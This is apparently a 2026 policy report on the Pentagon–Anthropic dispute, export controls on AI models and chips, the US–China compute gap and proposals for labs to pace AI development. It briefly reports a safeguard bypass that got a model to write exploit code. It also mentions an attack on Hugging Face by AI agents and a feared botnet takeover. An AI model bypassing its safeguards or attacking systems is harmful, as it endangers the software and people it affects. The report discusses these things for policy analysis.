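Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the bans in emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

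The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say in military operations. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. His under secretary Emil Michael worried that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the bans.

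Another incident increased his distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

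The Pentagon has a good argument that elected leaders should decide how to fight wars, since voters can remove them but not a company's executives. But a supplier that refuses two uses does not stop a government from buying elsewhere. Hegseth made this point when he met Amodei on February 24, saying that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for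 agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. One, passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier when "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under that law. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides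 were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing the government in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result on September 25 under a broader law from 2018. It held, two to one, that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whether or not that person means harm. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic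 for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could designate nearly any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deception or subversion and did not apply to a company that was open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

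On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when his article appeared, so the exclusion remained in force.

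### Whether the refusal changed what the military could do

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a rival lab would normally have to accept the term that Anthropic rejected. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

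Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did little to prevent autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If Amodei was right that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, similar models from other labs probably were too, and the military could still buy those. Another American company was ready to supply the military the same day, so the claim that somebody else would create the danger anyway was less speculative here than it often is.

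Replacing Claude still took some effort. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newest model, the withheld Mythos Preview. Officials evidently did not think other labs offered an equal substitute for every purpose. But Mythos's clearest advantage was in cybersecurity, and the military had less need for Claude in particular for surveillance or weapons.

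The refusal would have mattered more if other labs had joined it. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a court brief in their personal capacities, but RUSI says their employers stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with the national security establishment. A company that refuses alone may also lose a lot of money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

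Other labs have now seen that a company that refuses can lose far more than the contract in question. Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the Pentagon had done only that, the next company with similar doubts would have less to fear.

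The United States gave up no capability because of Anthropic's position and could buy one from another supplier, so the position was not unilateral disarmament. For the same reason, one supplier's contract was a weak safeguard. A law passed by Congress would bind the military whichever model it used, as would an international commitment stronger than the existing US–China statements on human involvement in military decisions.

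### The order to cut off foreigners

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

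Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

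Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If this is right, the order did not deny China any capability revealed in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

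Officials had better reason to worry about a more serious bypass, since only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking capabilities. But a ban based on nationality is a poor remedy for weak safeguards, because an American criminal could use the same bypass. The Commerce Department probably chose the ban because export law was the quickest tool it had.

It is doubtful that export law allowed this. Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the department had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The department had also based a worldwide ban on rules about military intelligence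 in particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The dispute ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick imposed the license requirement, and Anthropic cut off all users of both models |
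| June 26 | Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners using Mythos 5, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, which falls between the two weeks that Bove (2026) gives in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* and the approximately three weeks that Sobhan (2026) gives in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

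Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter did not define when he would restore them, and offered the company no hearing or appeal.

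The government apparently wanted the problem fixed quickly more than it wanted a lasting American monopoly. Soon after the order, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release (InfoQ, 2026).

### Early access for the government

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed another that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. He had planned to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on June 2 shortened the government's review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The argument about rivals had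 thus weakened a measure that involved only a short, optional delay for companies.

Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order rules out using this system to require licenses for new models.

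Lutnick's order to Anthropic made it harder to regard the system as voluntary. Spencer Fane calls the system "coercive in practice" because companies now know that the government can take a model offline without warning. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company considered optimal, according to Sobhan.

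In August the White House finished the detailed plan for vetting models but refused to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would store a model in a highly secure environment during the 30 days, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions.

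Such a late review could catch a flaw, like the one Amazon reported, before the public gets the model. It would do less to reduce dangers inside the company, where staff may have used the model for weeks, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

The plan also excludes open models. The government would therefore examine a closed model, which its developer can correct or withdraw, but not an equally capable American open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Chinese open-weight models would fall outside a voluntary American system even without this exclusion.

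Keeping the hacking tests secret makes some sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Hiding the general rules and the choice of trusted partners is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where a published law sets out when regulators may demand access to a model.

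### How allies reacted

The June order put allied governments in much the same position Michael feared for the Pentagon, dependent on a product that someone else could withdraw. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. RUSI points to a new package of EU measures for technological independence and to a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. Projects this large take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the order probably strengthened an existing demand for independence more than it created one.

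RUSI and the Stimson Center both expect American restrictions to push some countries toward Chinese AI. Chinese open-weight models were already popular. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, Singapore's national AI program builds on them, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These examples show that countries have an alternative, but not that the June order made any country switch.

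Open-weight models appeal to worried customers because no government can turn off a copy they already have. An American open-weight model would offer the same assurance, so the number of customers who turn to China will depend partly on whether American companies publish models as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones.

### Protecting a lead or losing customers

The order's defenders can argue that even friendly countries have to lose access if hostile agents can pose as ordinary customers there. Their argument is supported by Anthropic's inability to check nationality, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to identify itself. But such a service could also use an American account, so a ban on foreigners works only if there are good checks on everyone.

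Any lead in hacking that the order protected would also have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had come close to Mythos Preview in British tests, remained on sale to the public. An open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5 in November, so a ban kept in force since June would have been useful for about five months. Those months matter if defenders use them to repair their software, but the ban kept the best tool from many of them. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organizations and was still negotiating access for Project Glasswing's foreign members.

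The risk of a rush to Chinese suppliers is also easy to exaggerate. During the 18-day ban, foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of other American companies, so most had little reason to rebuild their systems around Qwen or Kimi. A longer or repeated ban would do more damage. Governments and large companies choose systems they expect to use for years, and they now have to allow for the chance that the US government will cut them off. If enough of them leave, American labs will lose revenue that helps pay for their lead.

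This order seems to do more harm than it prevents. The flaw that prompted it exposed little that weaker models could not already do, and Anthropic could have trained the new classifier without cutting anyone off. A restriction aimed at identified hostile users, or only at a model's most dangerous abilities, would alarm allies much less.

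## Denying China chips, rented computing power and model outputs

The June order restricted who could use two finished models. Export controls on chips began earlier and go much further, because they are meant to stop Chinese developers from building equally good models. Many supporters of these controls simply want the United States to win. Amodei also wants a lead so that American labs can be more careful.

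### Slowing the rival in order to slow down

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if Americans simply slowed down. He suggested first using export controls to build a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe, though he conceded that the plan "may be futile".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. But China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and Amodei thinks powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He argues that denying China chips and chip-making machines would therefore give democracies a buffer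 to build AI more carefully, while common laws and standards restrained the race among their own companies. He expects this to bring only "a slight moderation" of the pace.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it leaves the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate them. This matches the two-team model above, in which a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But in Anthropic's preferred future the lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody has given any of it up. Anthropic values the lead because it gives democracies time to set rules, and does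 not say how much of it, if any, American labs should give up.

The same controls can also support a race to build AGI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as half of a strategy for the United States to reach AGI first. The other half is to build as much computing power as possible at home and with allies.

### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed weaker ones that met the rules, such as the H20, but in 2025 the government effectively banned those too. Then in December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging license applications for it case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Internet Governance Project's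 *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that it exceeds the threshold for controlled chips almost tenfold.

Smugglers provide a second supply. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. In November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organizations to its restricted list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. These cases show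 that diversion is a large business, but they don't establish what share of China's computing power it provides.

Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly. China lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also wants tighter rules on older machines and their servicing.

### Computing power rented abroad

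Chinese developers can train models on rented chips. Until November, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and this gap also made the legal basis of the June order doubtful. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

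The Commerce Department then acted without Congress. Its November rule is meant to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers. The rule also adds license requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, calls the rule the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term.

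Nobody knows how much computing power this takes away. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount China rents at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Buyers worldwide have bought about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, so the range is about 3 to 45 percent of the total. The upper end is hard to believe, because Chinese executives say that a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding them back, but even the lower end is substantial.

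The rule will probably affect the training of Chinese models more than their spread, because once a Chinese lab publishes an open-weight model, a company from any country can run it for customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure that gives the United States its advantage also runs these models.

### Model outputs

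According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. The ban shut out foreign subsidiaries that had been legitimate customers, but it does little to stop fraudulent accounts, because a lab that hides its identity will also hide its owners. Fable 5's classifiers look for suspicious requests rather than checking who the customer is.

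Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, and wants labs to share what they learn about it with each other and the government. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Penalties could deter companies that do business in America, but they are harder to impose on those that do not.

Distillation matters more than most ways of catching up because the leader has no stronger model to distill, whereas a published algorithm can help everyone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique changes the competition only if it helps labs with little computing power much more than labs with a lot. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Distillation also takes computing power, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make it less effective.

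### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary with what they count:

| Source | US–China ratio | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | 6 | Computing power installed in the US against all that Chinese firms can use |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | Each country's capacity |
| Parrack | 9 | Each country's AI computing power |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | Each country's total processing power, in November 2025 |
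| Parrack | 3.5 | One leading US lab against a Chinese counterpart |

The ratio of 7 comes from Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, and the ratio of 10 comes from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Parrack's (2026) analysis for the research group Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives both 9 and 3.5.

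Rhodium's figure is probably lower than Parrack's 9 because it counts the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad as Chinese. Parrack's two figures differ because the 9 compares national totals, which include every lab and cloud company, while the 3.5 compares single labs. American computing power is divided among several frontier labs, and much of it serves ordinary customers. The ratio of 9 therefore shows roughly how much AI each country could run, and the ratio of 3.5 is the better guide to how fast each side's best lab can do research.

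The US lead over China in model capabilities is only a matter of months. Wang puts it at six to nine months, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* reports estimates of three to seven months for openly available Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could be up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons.

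### How far an American lab could cut back

Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage in computing power lets a US lab do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally capable. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because some of the work cannot be done in parallel.

If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent a, then 3.5^a = 1.9. This gives a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of computing power, and doubling the speed takes about four times as much. A US lab that keeps a share k of its research computing power has 3.5k times as much as its rival, and works (3.5k)^0.51 times as fast:

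| Research computing power the US lab keeps | Compared with its Chinese rival | Research speed compared with its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |
| 15% | About half | 0.7 times |

The lab could thus move 71 percent of its research computing power to safety, security or customers without falling behind in speed. This limit is 1 − 1/3.5 whatever the exponent, but the exponent determines how much smaller cuts slow the lab. Giving up half the computing power reduces speed by only about 30 percent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026), a proposal for American labs to slow down together, gives an example in which a lab cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. That leaves 30 percent of what the research had before, just above the 29 percent needed to keep pace.

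Even a lab that cuts further does not fall behind immediately. If it starts seven months ahead and then works at 0.7 times its rival's speed, it loses 0.3 months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts almost two years.

Parrack adds that the United States could run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, and each puts half a unit into research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5. If four American labs each spent half a unit on research, it would still have 14 times as much.

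### What stricter controls would add

Rhodium Group compares two policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would block chip smuggling and unregulated rental and end H200 sales to China. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies could rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. Under both policies, the gap in 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make.

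The last column of this table applies the calculation above to Rhodium's projections. It assumes that a US lab's advantage is 3.5 times when the national gap is 6 times, and that the two change in proportion.

| Policy | Year | Chinese chip production | Compute gap | Research computing power a US lab needs for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 6 times | 29% |
| Strict enforcement | 2027 | | 12 times | 14% |
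| Strict enforcement | 2030 | Weak growth | 17 times | 10% |
| Strict enforcement | 2030 | Strong growth | 5 times | 34% |
| Transactional | 2027 | | 7 times | 24% |
| Transactional | 2030 | Weak growth | 5 times | 34% |
| Transactional | 2030 | Strong growth | 3 times | 57% |

Doubling the gap by 2027 would raise the share of research computing power that a US lab could give up from 71 to 86 percent. Most of that share is available already, so on these figures American labs would not have to wait for tighter controls before slowing down. The controls matter more for keeping the share from shrinking. In the least favorable case, it would be only 43 percent by 2030.

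Rhodium thinks Washington will probably keep wavering between the two policies rather than adopt either in full, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House.

### What would happen to the lead if American labs slowed

If American labs do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, their lead should grow by about 11 months a year, measured at the Chinese pace. It doesn't seem to have done so. The AI Security Institute estimates that closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking had shrunk by July 2026. Those estimates leave out any stronger models that Chinese labs keep private, and hacking may not be representative of other fields. But the mismatch suggests that either Parrack's figure is too high or Chinese labs make up much of the difference by copying.

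Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that, if copying is the explanation, a slower American frontier would slow China as well. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill, and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. The seven-month lead in the example would then last longer than the simple calculation implies. But this effect would fade as Chinese labs caught up, because they would have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on their own research.

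Copying also makes security as important as speed. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can acquire most of it overnight by distillation or theft. He thinks slowing down would give labs time to protect themselves and might not delay them much overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

The plan's greatest danger is that controls could fail while American labs are holding back. If the United States came to have only three times China's computing power, a lab that had cut its research computing power to 29 percent of today's level would have about half as much as its rival and work only 0.7 times as fast. A sensible slowdown would therefore have to adjust to China's actual computing power, which is difficult given the uncertainty about rented chips.

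People disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Anthropic says an army could field a new AI ability within weeks. The Cipher Brief article argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing on the battlefield. If the article is right, the United States would risk little militarily by giving up those months and would gain little by denying them to China. Anthropic's view is more convincing for hacking, where Mythos Preview helped its users find flaws straight away.

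China's aims matter too. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He describes their effort as covering everything from chips to applications. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals, as Alibaba's roadmap shows, but they would have to reach them with scarce chips and perhaps without their government's full support.

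### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, military officials, arms companies and leading Democratic senators claimed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. Eisenhower resisted at first, then increased production. Progressive Hub's *Sober Assessment of Hypersonic Missile Dangers Needed, Not Hyperbole* recounts that American intelligence found in 1961 that the United States was far ahead, but that the Kennedy administration continued the build-up.

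Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likens the argument that slowing down would let China win to the missile gap, and thinks it misjudges what Beijing can do. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compare the alarm over DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Such mistakes may be even easier to make about AI. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), warned that a country could fake advances in AI quite easily and lead others to spend heavily on matching them.

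The comparison fits chips much better than models. The United States is far ahead in computing power, as it was in missiles. But Chinese models really are only months behind, and anyone can download and test the open-weight ones. Unlike a missile, an AI model can also help to build its successor.

If fear of China is exaggerated, the arguments for restricting China and against slowing down are both weaker. But the fear looks exaggerated because of an American advantage that is partly a result of the restrictions. The missile gap is a good reason to measure a rival's strength before reacting to it, but a much weaker reason to drop existing controls.

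### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The most common objection to chip controls is that they force China to build its own chip industry. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but thinks the ban on the H20 went too far. It argues that the ban encouraged Chinese self-sufficiency and cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, and that American companies need foreign sales to pay for their next products. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that controls gained time, but argues that they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese labs to use chips more efficiently.

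China's chip production sped up after the export controls, but that does not prove the controls were the cause. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the controls. In August 2025, China also asked publicly owned computing centers to buy more than half of their chips from domestic makers, according to the Brussels Report. China would therefore probably pursue chip independence even if the United States allowed all chip sales.

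Chinese chipmakers are still well behind American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading supplier, and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, Feith put the present figure at five to eight times. An analysis that Anthropic cites also accounts for the number of chips, and projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, are more impressed by China's progress but note that its top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

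In Rhodium's projections, strict controls do not reduce the US lead over China in 2030, even if critics are entirely right that the controls lead to strong growth in Chinese chip production and that a transactional policy would have kept growth weak. In that case, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls give it a much larger lead in 2027. If Chinese production grows strongly under either policy, the 2030 lead is fivefold with strict controls and threefold with a transactional policy.

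They could still do so later. If China made its own chips, it would have less reason to fear American threats, and supporters of sales hope that continued dependence would give Washington influence. The choice therefore depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. If recursive self-improvement gives someone a lasting lead before 2030, an advantage in 2027 is worth more than influence in 2035, but if AI develops gradually, the loss of influence and sales matters more.

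### Who gains from the controls

Nvidia has a financial reason to oppose controls. In October 2025 Huang complained that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He has also said that China is "right behind us" in AI computing. That claim helps his case, because banning chip sales to China achieves little if China can make its own. Blablová and Rahman reject the idea that China is about to pull ahead. The large American cloud companies would gain from Rhodium's transactional policy, because Chinese customers would have to rent computing power through them.

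Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls on chips and distillation, because they would make the cheaper Chinese models it competes with worse. Fewer chips for China may also mean more for American buyers, including Anthropic. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition. But Anthropic gave up revenue when it turned away Chinese-owned customers, and Amodei complains that even simple restrictions are so hard to pass because there are trillions of dollars to be made from AI.

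These interests are a reason to check both companies' figures. Independent estimates of chip production support Anthropic's figures more than Nvidia's, but they do not show that Anthropic would use a larger lead to act more cautiously. Anthropic has promised to delay when it is clearly ahead, and that depends on its lead over American competitors as well as Chinese ones. Export controls can hold back Alibaba and DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Google would still be close behind.

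## The 2026 proposals for AI companies to slow down together

In June 2026 a report from Anthropic's institute argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in February, when it made its pledge to pause conditional. Over the next six months employees of several labs, and then Anthropic's chief executive, proposed ways for the labs to slow down together.

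### The employees' statement

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy made that day of the list of signatories, has 867 named and 267 anonymous employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the total soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

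The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing committed nobody to a delay, which probably made it easier for senior executives and whole companies to support the request.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. He thought pacing was "in everyone's interest".

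If the signatories mean what they say, the labs' situation is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But even in a stag hunt, such statements are weak evidence of what a lab intends to do. In the version near the start of this report, a player who races gets 5 if the rival restrains and 2 if the rival also races. A lab that secretly plans to race would therefore also want its rivals to believe in a joint slowdown, so each lab needs some way to see what the others are doing.

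### Amodei's three steps

In January, Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he wrote that labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

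He still thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

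Amodei does not want labs to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

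Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other labs. This step requires a company to give up some privacy but does not slow it down. It matters because the other two steps depend on someone being able to check that companies are complying.

### How evaluators would check a pledge

Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already recommended that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluator who only tests a finished model can assess how dangerous it is, but not whether the company trained it more slowly than it could have or how the company's own researchers have been using it.

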